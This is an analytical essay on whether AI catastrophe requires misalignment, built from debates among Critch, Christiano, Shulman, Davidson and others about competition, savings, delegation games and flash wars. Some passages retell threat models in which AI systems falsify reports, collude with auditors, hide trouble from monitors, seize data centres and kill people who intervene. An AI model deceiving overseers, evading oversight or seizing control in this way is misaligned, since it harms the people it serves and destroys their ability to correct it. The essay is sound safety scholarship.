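Critch says little about individual decisions because he wants readers to notice the pressure behind them. In his post, he suggests that a process which keeps reaching the same result probably contains a control loop, a mechanism that returns it to its course after a disturbance, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competition, which favours faster and more powerful production and eliminates slower production, including human workers.

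The later versions illustrate the loop. In version 1c, governments are more alert than in version 1a and demand regular reports from the firms and their banks. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or fall behind. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would take a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Version 1d is about automated organisations that trade in a digital currency. They give away houses, cars and yachts to discourage opposition, and they grow from a handful of deployments to covering the planet with factories in little more than a year.

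Critch gives two explanations of the ending. In the first, many agents destroyed humanity through their combined behaviour, with each playing a significant part. In the second, competitive pressure gradually excluded humans, initially from control and finally from existence. He considers these compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. One intervention, based on the first explanation, is to give every agent a strong enough preference against human extinction. Another, based on the second, is to reduce the pressure and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. Critch calls both kinds of intervention valuable and arguably necessary.

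If Critch is right about the loop, regulating firms one at a time will fail, but that doesn't show that the firms are aligned. Version 1c changes who carries out the steps in 1a but keeps the systems' goals the same. The sentence about opaque objectives appears in both, and 1d contains a close equivalent. To test whether the ending depends on misalignment, Critch would have to keep the competition and change the goals, which none of the four versions does. Goals matter in his own restaurant example too. The group arrives whoever leads it, but only because the walkers want dinner.

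Critch might respond that the loop produces the misalignment. If aligned systems are slower or more expensive, competition will replace them with unaligned ones, no matter who built the first systems. Claim (a) would then still hold, because the disaster would require misalignment, but (b) would be false, because competition would be the main cause. But this argument works only if aligned systems remain slower or more expensive, and the RAAP idea gives no reason to expect that.

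### The same plot, told as misalignment

Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) had already described a similar decline, in which machine learning makes people far better at getting what they can measure than at getting what they care about. They end up with lower reported crime instead of less crime, and with wealth on paper instead of real control over resources. Human reasoning gradually becomes too weak to correct this. The essay also describes a more abrupt danger from systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while doing so helps them.

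In April 2021, soon after Critch's post, Christiano published another story with a plot close to the Production Web's. AI systems design factories, choose investments and plan for war. People can no longer follow the work, so they judge it by its results. The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it. Engineers respond by adding sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising systems for any fraud discovered later. This works for a time, and people become healthier and happier by every measure they have. But the systems have learned to avoid reports of trouble rather than trouble itself. Eventually machines seize the cameras and data centres, replace the records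 with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Competition matters in this story too. Frightened people could still shut everything down for a while, but a country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance. But Christiano said that every machine in the story is misaligned, and he gave specifics when Critch pressed him. The adviser can foresee that its client will be unhappy once the fraud comes out. Automated watchdogs frighten or reassure people depending on what those people asked for, whereas an aligned watchdog would honestly explain the likely outcome and suggest ways to avoid it. The machines that build the sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses for later attackers. In each case the system does something it can easily tell its operators don't want, which is the kind of evidence Critch had asked Kosoy for.

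Christiano did not claim that misalignment was the only cause. He thought better institutions, an advance deal between the parties or a competent world government could also have prevented the disaster. Rohin Shah, who reviewed both stories, found each plausible only if alignment and coordination both failed.

Christiano's story also casts doubt on how much the skipped check-ins explain the catastrophe in the Production Web. Critch's boards gradually stop checking, whereas the people in Christiano's story build an enormous apparatus to check more and more, and still lose because the systems work towards whatever the checks can detect. More oversight of this kind may therefore only delay the catastrophe if the systems are badly misaligned, and less oversight should not be fatal if they are faithful. Skipping check-ins would decide the outcome only if the systems fell between these extremes,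 faithful enough to respond to correction but flawed enough to become lethal without it. Critch may well think that real systems will be like that, but then his story depends on a particular degree of misalignment, and he cannot also say that alignment is beside the point.

### Critch's later version

Near the end of the 2021 exchange, Critch sketched a case in which AI systems serve their users. Two rival cultures, A and B, both intend to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture forms that cares more about efficient business than about those values, and its technology is aligned with it. The subculture makes A more productive, in steps too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to negotiate. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders have little control over the subculture, so B allows a similar one to grow. Power passes to people who have no commitment to human survival, and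 eventually they too lose control of their own existence, by choice or through carelessness.

Christiano asked why the subculture would win, given that people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. Critch answered that these people would often find it easiest to gain influence by copying the subculture or investing in it. He also expected the production-minded groups on each side to cooperate with each other better than the cultures around them did. Christiano could not see why, because an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would work against such cooperation. They did not resolve the point.

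Critch returned to the subject in October 2024 in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, where he calls the danger industrial dehumanization. Companies gradually automate a set of industries that can together sustain an economy without humans, and humanity dies out through causes such as pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict. Critch puts the total probability of this at 55%, with 44 percentage points falling between 2030 and 2040, and expects the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. He wants to preserve industries that specifically care for humans, such as healthcare, so that some businesses still have a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive.

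Critch's 2024 post adds a motive. He expects extinction because a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of humans will be "okay with that". This gives him answers to the questions Christiano asked in 2021. The firms can keep producing without limit because the people who control them don't object. Those people accept the outcome, so their systems have not acted against their wishes. An honest executive can warn its board, and the board will ignore the warning. Nobody secures the oxygen because nobody with enough power insists on it. Every AI system in this version could be trying to do what its principal wants.

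But the fault now lies with people. Critch's routes to industrial dehumanization include loss of control over AI and successionism, the view that AI should, or at least may, take humanity's place. He thinks loss of control would be the more likely cause if all humans were dead by 2035, so his explanation of the fastest cases comes close to misalignment. The slower cases require powerful people who accept everyone's extinction. A critic could reply that those people chose harm, although a person can accept a result without aiming at it.

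A commenter on the 2024 post doubted that the slow process would ever finish. The commenter expects attack to be much easier than defence, in which case technology advanced enough to run an economy without humans would probably also let someone kill everyone quickly. Someone would then use that technology, deliberately or by accident, before industry squeezed humans out, even if people had nominally solved the problem of controlling AI. This objection is about which disaster would come first, and it does not show that Critch's version is incoherent.

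The 2024 version, unlike the original, meets Christiano's demand for a story whose individual decisions make sense with aligned AI. But Critch still has to answer what Christiano asked about the subculture in 2021 by explaining why people who don't mind extinction would come to own so much more than people who do. Most people presumably do mind, and if AI systems are aligned, their systems will serve them as faithfully as anyone else's.

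## Would competition squeeze out people who own well-aligned AI?

People who want to avoid extinction could end up owning very little, even with faithful AI systems, because they spend money on things other than investment. An owner who pays for food, clean air and children has less left to invest than one who reinvests everything, so the reinvestor's wealth grows faster. After enough growth, the reinvestors hold nearly everything and can outbid everyone else for land and water. Critch made this selection argument in the 2021 exchange, writing that entities whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more tend to beat entities that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. He thought that, in the limit, an economy devoted to maximally efficient investment would leave no room for humans.

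Christiano agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it very weak. If the average savings rate is 99 per cent and his own is 95 per cent, he said, his share of the world will have fallen "by about half" by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

### What it costs to save less

Christiano did not show his working. Here are two ways to reconstruct it, both own arithmetic and not his.

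In the first, wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate. While the whole economy grows by a factor of 10,000, the wealth of someone who saves 95 per cent grows by 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99. Dividing by 10,000 gives the change in his share:

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

In the second, the savings rate is the fraction of his whole stock of wealth that an owner keeps each time the economy doubles. Growth of 10,000-fold is about 13.3 doublings, and each one multiplies his share by 0.95/0.99:

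(0.95/0.99)^13.3 ≈ 0.58

The second figure is closer to Christiano's half. Even so, the 95 per cent saver is thousands of times richer than when he started. His wealth has fallen only relative to other people's, which matters mainly for things in fixed supply, such as farmland, where richer buyers can outbid him.

Both versions also assume that the savings rate stays at 95 per cent for ever, which is too pessimistic. Staying alive costs a roughly fixed amount, so it takes an ever smaller fraction of a growing fortune. Suppose an owner's needs take 5 per cent of his capital income at the start and never rise. If he reinvests the rest at a return r, his wealth after time t is his starting wealth multiplied by 0.05 + 0.95e^(rt). For a rival who reinvests everything, the multiplier is e^(rt), so the owner never falls more than 5 per cent behind, however long growth continues.

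The same sum is brutal for someone with little capital. If his needs cost twice his capital income and he has no wages, his multiplier is 2 − e^(rt), and he has nothing left by the time the rival's wealth has doubled. Christiano's reply therefore covers people who can live off their capital when wages stop. Everyone else needs support from somebody. (Both sums assume constant prices. If rivals bid up the price of food, more people fall into the second group.)

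Christiano added that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers. Low-tax countries might win out, but he expected that to happen even more slowly, and much more slowly than wars redistribute property. If competition did harm people, he thought it would more likely be through a race for space with insecure property rights, or a war between blocs that save at different rates.

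### When care for humans slows growth

Critch conceded that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he disagreed about the early years, when several groups are acquiring powerful AI at once. He thought short-sighted organisations that only want power would quickly outcompete the rest then. A firm that keeps its check-ins, for instance, is slower at everything it does. He thought this would happen because the people who build the short-sighted organisations fail to reach an agreement.

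That is a different kind of cost. If caring for humans lowers an owner's growth rate by a fraction x while the economy grows by a factor G, his share is multiplied by G^(−x). The table (own arithmetic again) gives the fraction of the original share that remains:

| Growth rate lower by | Economy grows 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Christiano's saver, first method) | 83% | 69% | 57% |
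| 20% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

So the dispute is about whether caring for humans only adds to consumption or directly slows growth. Consumption lowers growth too, which is why the first row is below 100 per cent, but people can survive on a small share of a large income, and that share shrinks as they get richer. A firm that needs twice as long to make each decision remains at a disadvantage however large it grows. Critch's story of the subculture includes no estimate of this growth penalty.

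The size of the penalty probably depends on alignment. An owner who trusts his system can let it run at full speed for years and tell it later what to do with the money, so the penalty is close to zero. If he doesn't trust it, he has to supervise it, which is slow. In 2025, one of Davidson's critics expected the alignment tax to be large enough for competition to keep people from using aligned systems. The selection argument would then have force, but the catastrophe would involve misaligned AI.

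A large enough actor can also grow more slowly without being squeezed out. Carl Shulman argued in 2021 that the governments of major powers could accept a heavy penalty for safety and still stay ahead of smaller actors. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. Simple arithmetic supports his argument for moderate penalties. A bloc with ten times its rival's resources that grows 20 per cent more slowly keeps its lead until the rival has grown 100,000-fold, but if it grows 50 per cent more slowly, the rival catches up after growing only 100-fold. Shulman allowed that the situation could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could block them.

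### Values that can wait

For the very long run, Christiano cited Shulman's argument about colonising space. Two neighbouring civilisations begin to expand at the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the other, called the Locusts, only wants to spread. The first civilisation can send out self-copying probes just as the Locusts do, with an added instruction to start producing welfare once there is nothing left to claim. Shulman suggested that this instruction might take up a billionth of a probe's storage and slow its journey by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the other probes would be 0.01 light years behind.

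The argument depends on the race ending, which it would because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. With unlimited room, even a disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually be ruinous. The instruction also has to survive being copied many times, and Shulman expected error-correcting codes to preserve it. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on burning the cosmic commons Shulman was answering, agreed that the strategy could work but said it would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter thought patience would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

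Shulman's estimate is persuasive for values that can wait, since his probes can put off happiness for billions of years. But people on Earth have to keep breathing during the race, and his estimate doesn't cover the resources needed to keep them alive, which is what the Production Web is about.

### Copying the rival's strategy

Christiano (2019) had already given the general form of his reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. The assumption is that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Humans could then divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, and by symmetry expect to finish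 with 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano credits that step to Jessica Taylor. Money is the clearest case, because an aligned AI can make the same trades as an unaligned one and pay the proceeds into its owner's account.

Christiano doesn't believe the assumption is strictly true. He treats it as a sensible default and lists eleven ways in which it could fail. He considers a failure of AI alignment the most important, because if every smart AI wants to make paperclips, building a smart AI is no use to anyone who wants something else. The other ten can occur even if people's own AI is faithful:

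- Values drift between generations, so heirs use the wealth for something its first owners didn't want.
- Institutions pursue agendas of their own, and some agendas may make an institution more effective than others.
- Humans are fragile, and a rival that doesn't need them can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems they live on.
- An aligned AI does what its owner wants, so a rival can redirect it by manipulating the owner.
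- People may be easier to win over to a simple ideology than to complicated values.
- A minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of it, and the majority cannot copy that threat.
- Reckless actors can use productive but dangerous methods that careful actors avoid.
- Actors with simple, explicit values may find it easier to combine than humans do.
- Civilisations like ours may exert some of their influence through simulations, where the best strategy is hard to guess.
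- People want other things besides long-run influence. If the AI spends everything on influence and humans spend a tenth of what they have, the AI might end up with 10 per cent of it.

The last item is the savings argument again. Christiano thought it gave unaligned AI a one-time advantage that a majority could recover, for instance by taxing savers. Fragility is the hardest item for owners of aligned AI. As a fallback, Christiano suggested putting people into storage and reviving them later, which he thought workable, very unpopular and almost certainly unnecessary. Davidson has a similar worst case for heads of state and chief executives, who could sit in a bunker or have their brains scanned while their AI delegates compete on the surface, though this is much harder to picture for eight billion people.

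Several of these failures need somebody to make the threat or take the risk. That could be an unaligned AI or a person whose AI is perfectly obedient. The critic would call the second case misuse. Drifting values and self-serving institutions need neither misalignment nor misuse, although Christiano was less worried about them.

Comments under the 2019 post raised two further problems. One commenter compared the assumption to a gunfight, where copying the other man's shot doesn't help once he has fired. The other problem was that a hidden group with well under 1 per cent of the world's resources might destroy everyone else if attack is easier than defence. The reply was that the assumption only requires an equally good strategy to exist, whether or not anyone copies it in time. This defends the definition, but it doesn't help people who never learn that they have an opponent. Christiano thought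 a large majority could usually do better by stopping a dangerous minority outright.

Wei Dai raised the other problem. He doubted that a system could defer to its owner and still compete, because a system that respects its owner's short-term wishes, including mistaken ones, will do worse than one free to follow plans the owner can't understand. Christiano replied that he had a broad wish in mind, where the owner asks the system to make them rich and keep them in control of the company, and lets it choose the business. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower wishes, such as booking an appointment, and suspected him of using the narrow sense to argue for safety and the broad one to argue for competitiveness. Christiano said that he had always meant the preferences people would have on reflection. Another participant still counted six different senses of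 "short-term" in the discussion.

In the same thread, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, a failure he thought belonged in the post. A technical solution to alignment wouldn't prevent that.

### Who would collect the income?

The gradual disempowerment paper prompted a debate in 2025 over what would happen to ordinary savers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that humans will stop earning wages. But some will still own capital, and he argues that superhuman AI can invest it for them unless a misaligned system sabotages the work. He sees no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own capital themselves, since an owner can compete by leaving his AI to make as much money as it can without oversight.

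The paper cites an essay on this hope, Beren's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which describes a future in which humans contribute little to the economy and live off their capital. Beren considers this possible, and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but doesn't expect it by default in a competitive AI economy. One of the paper's authors drew on the essay to argue that index funds would struggle to track an economy in the middle of a radical technological change. Davidson answered that he had in mind AI systems that pick investments as venture capitalists do now, and that these would fail only if they were fairly egregiously misaligned. He seems right on this point, because a faithful and capable adviser would move its client's money out of an index that no longer tracked the economy.

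But the adviser can only buy what the law allows. A participant who replied on that author's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. He asked whether this was misalignment or a mostly unintended result of consumer protection laws and rules that discourage companies from going public. It is plainly the second, so savers can miss out on the growth even if no AI is misaligned. Another commenter replied that the same rules shut out AI systems at least as firmly, so the gains would go to the humans who have access. That would concentrate power among those humans, but it doesn't explain how all humans could lose.

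Returns also vary with the size of a fortune. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cites Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the initial endowment. Piketty attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and reach a wider range of investments. Lower returns impose a growth penalty of the kind shown in the table. If a small investor earns 8 per cent a year, a large one earns 10, and both reinvest everything, the 20 per cent row applies to the small investor.

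AI might close part of that gap. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the argument that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return, which would leave the distribution of wealth roughly fixed. Good advice for everyone would remove the advantage of better managers, but not of better access. A fixed distribution also wouldn't help people who start with almost nothing. According to Federal Reserve data in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), the richest 1 per cent of Americans held 50.2 per cent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the third quarter of 2025, and the poorer half held 1.1 per cent. Many in that half would be like the man whose needs exceed his capital income.

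### Taxes and property rights

Davidson relies on taxation to provide for people without capital. If AI systems earn substantial wages, he thinks humans could easily tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and share out the money. The state could also give everyone a stake, require them to invest it, and let them withdraw only the interest, so that it would not have to redistribute again each year. But people who withdraw all their interest save nothing, so their capital stays constant while the economy grows 10,000-fold, and their share falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was. They might live very comfortably, but they would have almost no economic influence with which to defend the arrangement.

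Whether a state can collect enough tax depends partly on where the owners of AI live. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares the United States, which hosts the owners, with the United Kingdom and the European Union, which pay owners abroad, and finds that the two groups need almost opposite policies. In the model, governments that tax adequately stay solvent and even build up a public fund of shares, while a government that promises a universal income on too small a tax base ends up with explosive debt. Solvency depends on adequate taxation, not on whether households, the state or foreigners own the capital. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but none of the results requires an AI system that disobeys its owner.

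One of Davidson's critics expected a tax on machine income to run into the same trouble as a corporate tax, because machines could organise themselves to blur the line between consumption, employment and investment. Davidson thought this was an interesting way an economy could shift towards serving AI systems' goals. Whether it involves misalignment depends on who benefits. A system that hides its owner's profits on the owner's instructions is still aligned with its owner, though other humans lose the tax revenue, whereas a system that disguises its own consumption as a business cost is misaligned.

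All of this depends on a state that enforces property rights and collects taxes for its citizens. One of the paper's authors argued that the state would therefore matter more than it does now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. The author replied that wages limit the damage from a theft. A worker who loses his savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. After full automation, everyone would be in the pensioner's position and might never recover from a single expropriation. A human government could use obedient AI to carry it out, so this failure doesn't require misaligned AI, but it does require people who decide to take the property.

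The same author gave a gentler example of how ownership can become nominal. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty. Centuries ago the king could spend that money and had a large say in how it was collected, but now he has very little control over it. Humans might likewise receive income on paper while institutions decide what happens to it. As with the share price, whether an AI that serves such an institution is misaligned depends on who its principal is.

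### Could AI systems earn and keep the money?

Humans as a whole can lose their income only if it goes to someone or something else. Davidson considered what would happen if AI systems were paid. Because people can build more computing hardware quickly, he expected competition among AI workers to push their wages down towards the cost of running them. The AIs would spend all their wages on renting hardware and have nothing to save, so most income would go to humans who own capital.

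A critic objected that, by the same reasoning, monkeys would have nothing to fear from human control of the economy, since humans would multiply until they lived at subsistence level. Davidson answered that hardly any of the human economy exists to provide for monkeys, while an economy in which humans hold all the spare income would produce what humans want. The critic also compared AI workers to companies. If competition always drove revenue down to costs, no company could ever grow, yet some earn a surplus and turn it into a lasting advantage through economies of scale or network effects. Davidson granted that AI wages would probably stay slightly above running costs. Even a slight surplus is enough to restart the selection argument, with AI systems as the high savers. But the systems would have to keep that surplus, and a system that keeps money its owner wants is misaligned.

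The exception is an AI that people have deliberately set free. Davidson says people may come to empathise with AI systems and let them own things, even though competition doesn't require it. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* favours a peaceful transition to humans and AIs sharing power, and borrows Beren's comparison of human owners to the landed aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. An AI that owns itself and its earnings has no principal, so the intent standard doesn't apply to it. If such AIs saved more than humans did, people would lose their share without misalignment in that sense and without anyone intending harm.

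Economic models of full automation do little to settle how likely competition is to squeeze out human owners. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) concludes that human wages fall to zero as AGI capital accumulates without limit, but this doesn't follow from its production function at the usual parameter values. In a function of that type, more capital raises the marginal product of a fixed amount of human labour, although labour's share of income can fall towards zero. A falling share is still bad for people who live on wages, but the lost income share goes to the owners of the AGI capital, who may be human.

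*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) separates human-owned capital from AGI-owned capital and defines a "power shift" measure, S, as the share of total income that comes from the wages of AGI labour and the returns on AGI-owned capital. S includes all the wages of AGI labour, regardless of who receives them, so it can be high even in an economy where humans own every system and collect everything the systems earn. It therefore measures how much of the economy runs on AGI, but not who can spend the proceeds.

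## Can faithful AI agents jointly bring about what none of their principals wants?

A faithful AI system works for its own principal, but a choice that benefits each principal can ruin all of them if everyone makes it. This can happen without AI, as when each fishing boat earns more by catching more, whatever the other boats do, until the fishery collapses. Barfuss et al., in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, call this a social dilemma, in which every actor has an incentive to behave selfishly, yet everyone would be better off if all cooperated. If faithful AI systems could get into a social dilemma that threatened human survival, that would count against claim (a), because the catastrophe would need neither a disobedient system nor a person who wanted it.

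In 2021, Kosoy suggested that Critch's Production Web story might have been about this possibility but apparently wasn't. Critch replied that this was what he meant. He later compared the Production Web to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each automated part of a culture does what its host wants by working faster and keeping up with rivals, and together these actions destroy the hosts. He expected firms to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to serve their own stakeholders, which requires less reliability than keeping humanity alive.

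### Ten thousand firms and one safeguard

An invented example shows how this could work (the figures are own arithmetic). Each of 10,000 firms runs a costly safeguard and has a faithful AI adviser. A firm that drops its safeguard gains 0.1 per cent of what survival is worth to it, and adds 0.001 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The added risk costs the firm 0.001 per cent of the value of survival, so it gains a hundred times what it loses. This is true whatever the other firms do. An adviser that cares only about its own firm recommends dropping the safeguard, and if all 10,000 firms follow that advice, the risk becomes

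1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Each firm has gained 0.1 per cent and lost 9.5 per cent. (Whether a firm that adds so little risk has done wrong is a separate matter.)

Whether the trap arises depends on how many actors share the risk. If the firms merged into two giants, each would be responsible for half of it. Dropping the safeguard would then lose each giant nearly 5 per cent. If the gain were still only 0.1 per cent, each would do better to keep the safeguard, even if the other dropped its own. The table divides a total risk of about 10 percentage points equally among the actors and keeps each actor's gain at 0.1 per cent.

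| Number of actors | Risk each one adds | Best choice for each one alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 points | Drop the safeguard |
| 1,000 | 0.01 points | Drop the safeguard |
| 100 | 0.1 points | About even |
| 10 | 1 point | Keep the safeguard |
| 2 | 5 points | Keep the safeguard |

Having few actors doesn't guarantee restraint, because the gain may be much larger than 0.1 per cent. Suppose dropping a safeguard cuts a government's chance of being conquered by 20 percentage points, and the government considers conquest half as bad as extinction. The gain is then worth 10 per cent of the value it places on survival, which outweighs an extra 5-point risk of extinction.

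A truthful adviser can explain all of this to its firm without changing the firm's choice, because that choice already rests on accurate beliefs. The other firms create almost all the risk whether or not this one keeps its safeguard. Changing the choice requires an enforced agreement. The fine for cheating would have to exceed the net gain from it, which is 0.099 per cent of the value of survival. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the fine has to be ten times larger. Without inspectors, every firm has reason to sign the agreement and then break it, and a faithful AI would help it do so.

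Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) prove a more general result in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, for games in which each principal leaves every decision to one agent. They score an agent's alignment by how closely its preferences match its principal's, and its individual capability by how well it responds to what the other agents do. They show that two agents can score perfectly on both measures while the game's only Nash equilibrium leaves their principals arbitrarily far short of the best average result available.

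Their introductory example involves two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beach road 2, but if both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers want exactly what their cars pursue. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they split up, the average rises to 4, but the car on the beach road gets only 2. Both passengers would be better off if the cars took turns over many trips, but only if the car that got the motorway first then took the beach road when its turn came.

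This proof doesn't refute critics who expect very capable AI to be good at cooperating. Sourbut and colleagues treat cooperation as an additional capability of the group. They choose their measures so that agents who are fully aligned and fully capable, both individually and collectively, get their principals the best achievable result. The remaining disagreement is whether systems that serve one principal well would also have that collective capability.

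### Governments with honest advisers

Shulman replied to Critch that governments could stop the firms. He assumes a modest standard of alignment, in which a government's own AI will not blatantly lie to it about the coming extermination of humanity. Superintelligent advisers would then warn the leaders of the major powers that unregulated AI or a war between their countries could kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons. At home, their AI advisers would help them detect and suppress any AI company or product that tried to overthrow the state. Internationally, a handful of powers could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain with one another and their economic lead over everyone else allows them to slow down.

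This would solve the problem of the 10,000 firms without requiring any board to be selfless, because a government can inspect and fine the firms. It also answers Critch's point that competition law keeps boards from making a deal, since a government whose members expect to die can change the law.

Shulman expected leaders to treat the danger like nuclear war, where they fear for their own lives, rather than like climate change. Another participant supported the comparison, arguing that many near misses without a nuclear war imply strong pressure away from the worst outcomes. Others have since used climate change to argue the opposite, since governments already have something like an honest oracle in the reports of the UN's climate panel and still do too little.

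The Production Web fits each comparison only in part. Its final stage would kill the leaders, as a nuclear war might, but its early stages resemble climate change, because each year of delay adds only a little risk and brings a visible economic gain. Shulman's argument is strongest if the advisers can convince the leaders of the later danger while the firms can still be stopped without much sacrifice.

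Critch asked whether Shulman was saying that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom on human control of AI. Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race this way during this century until humanity died out. Shulman conceded that the two countries "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it very hard to imagine the corporate version happening without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments. He thought competition mattered mainly because it would lead people to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom.

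Shulman was therefore defending something close to claim (b). He thought reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove a "supermajority" of the risk. Given his concession, claim (a) depends on whether it counts as misuse when a government knowingly gambles with everyone's lives.

### The flash war

Critch's flash war involves two powers of the kind Shulman had in mind. A malfunction in one country's detection system sets off the annihilation that both had threatened as a deterrent.

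In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch accepts that one could call this an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But he also considers the practice of deterring threats with threats an essential cause, along with the countries' distrust of each other and their lack of any way to de-escalate. Suppose each detector has a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal false alarm in any year (this is again our own arithmetic). Over 50 years, the two detectors create a 9.5 per cent risk of annihilation. Detectors ten times as reliable would reduce it to about 1 per cent. An agreement to wait and check before retaliating would also reduce it, even with the same detectors. Since either change would lower the risk, there is reason to accept both descriptions, as Critch does.

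After Shulman's concession, a commenter proposed a flash war in which no leader knowingly takes an enormous risk and no system is badly misaligned. Governments hand most military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems, which mostly try to serve their governments, commit themselves to retaliating at the slightest provocation. They tell their governments about these commitments and sincerely argue that this is the best strategy and won't lead to catastrophe. Then something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best chance is to leave the systems in charge. The systems bargain badly and can't tell how determined the other side is, so they fight until civilisation collapses or everyone is dead.

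Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems that were so incompetent. He expected that an AI able to launch nuclear weapons without human direction would be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. He said bargaining could still fail and destroy both sides, but the AI should have given its government a calibrated forecast, so on average the outcome shouldn't be much of a surprise.

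The commenter replied that leaders might trust the systems for bad reasons. If the systems outperform humans in many fields, leaders may assume they also do so in war, and competition may push governments to deploy them before testing that assumption. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might fear that doing so mid-war would give the enemy a decisive advantage. The commenter added that if leaders did judge the systems correctly, this might be only because researchers had already worked out how to test AI for cooperation.

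For this story to work, the systems have to be wrong about their own abilities. A system that knew it was bad at bargaining would warn its government, as Shulman expected. But current training doesn't guarantee that a system good at planning a campaign will know how bad it is at judging an enemy's resolve, so the story is coherent. It is a counterexample to step 4 of the critic's argument, which assumed that intent-aligned systems would foresee the catastrophe. Shulman's reply makes the story less likely, which matters for claim (b), but one coherent case is enough to refute claim (a). The critic could still call the leaders reckless for trusting untested systems with nuclear weapons, and count recklessness as misuse.

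### Why capable negotiators can still fail

Now suppose the systems are competent as well as faithful. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who harm one another can, under certain conditions, reach an efficient result by bargaining. The usual conditions are that everyone knows who has which rights, bargaining costs almost nothing, and the parties can enforce their agreements.

AI could help most by reducing the work of bargaining, since 10,000 firms form about 50 million pairs and machines could hold far more negotiations than people could. Rights are harder to settle. If a firm has a right to drop its safeguard, it can threaten to do so and demand payment for holding back, which gives other firms a reason to make the same threat. Requiring every firm to sign before an agreement takes effect would make each signature decisive, but it would also let any firm demand a high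 price for signing. A government can deal with both problems by imposing a rule on firms, but no court has the power to impose one on governments.

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight when war is so costly. He showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his theory to states racing to build artificial superintelligence, and gives the example of a country called Strongland that has an 80 per cent chance of beating its rival, Weakville. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10 (the costs and the rest of the sums are this report's own). Strongland expects 70 from a war and Weakville 10, so any peaceful division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is better for both.

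Fearon found essentially two reasons why fully rational states might miss such a deal. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. If Weakville has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 45 per cent, it expects 35 from a war. Strongland doesn't know this and offers 20. Weakville refuses, and they fight, although both would have been better off if Strongland had offered 40. Weakville could announce that it has the weapon, but it would have reason to say the same if it didn't. Before the war of 1904–5, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggests that the army's policy of secrecy may have been responsible.

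Intent alignment doesn't remove this obstacle. An aligned system tells its own government the truth because the government wants it to, and it will also bluff the enemy if the government wants that. Two governments might let a jointly built AI inspect both arsenals and report only each side's chances of winning, which could work if both trusted the inspector. But some weapons, such as hidden submarines, lose much of their value if the enemy gets even a hint of where they are, so governments would have reason to keep the inspector away from them.

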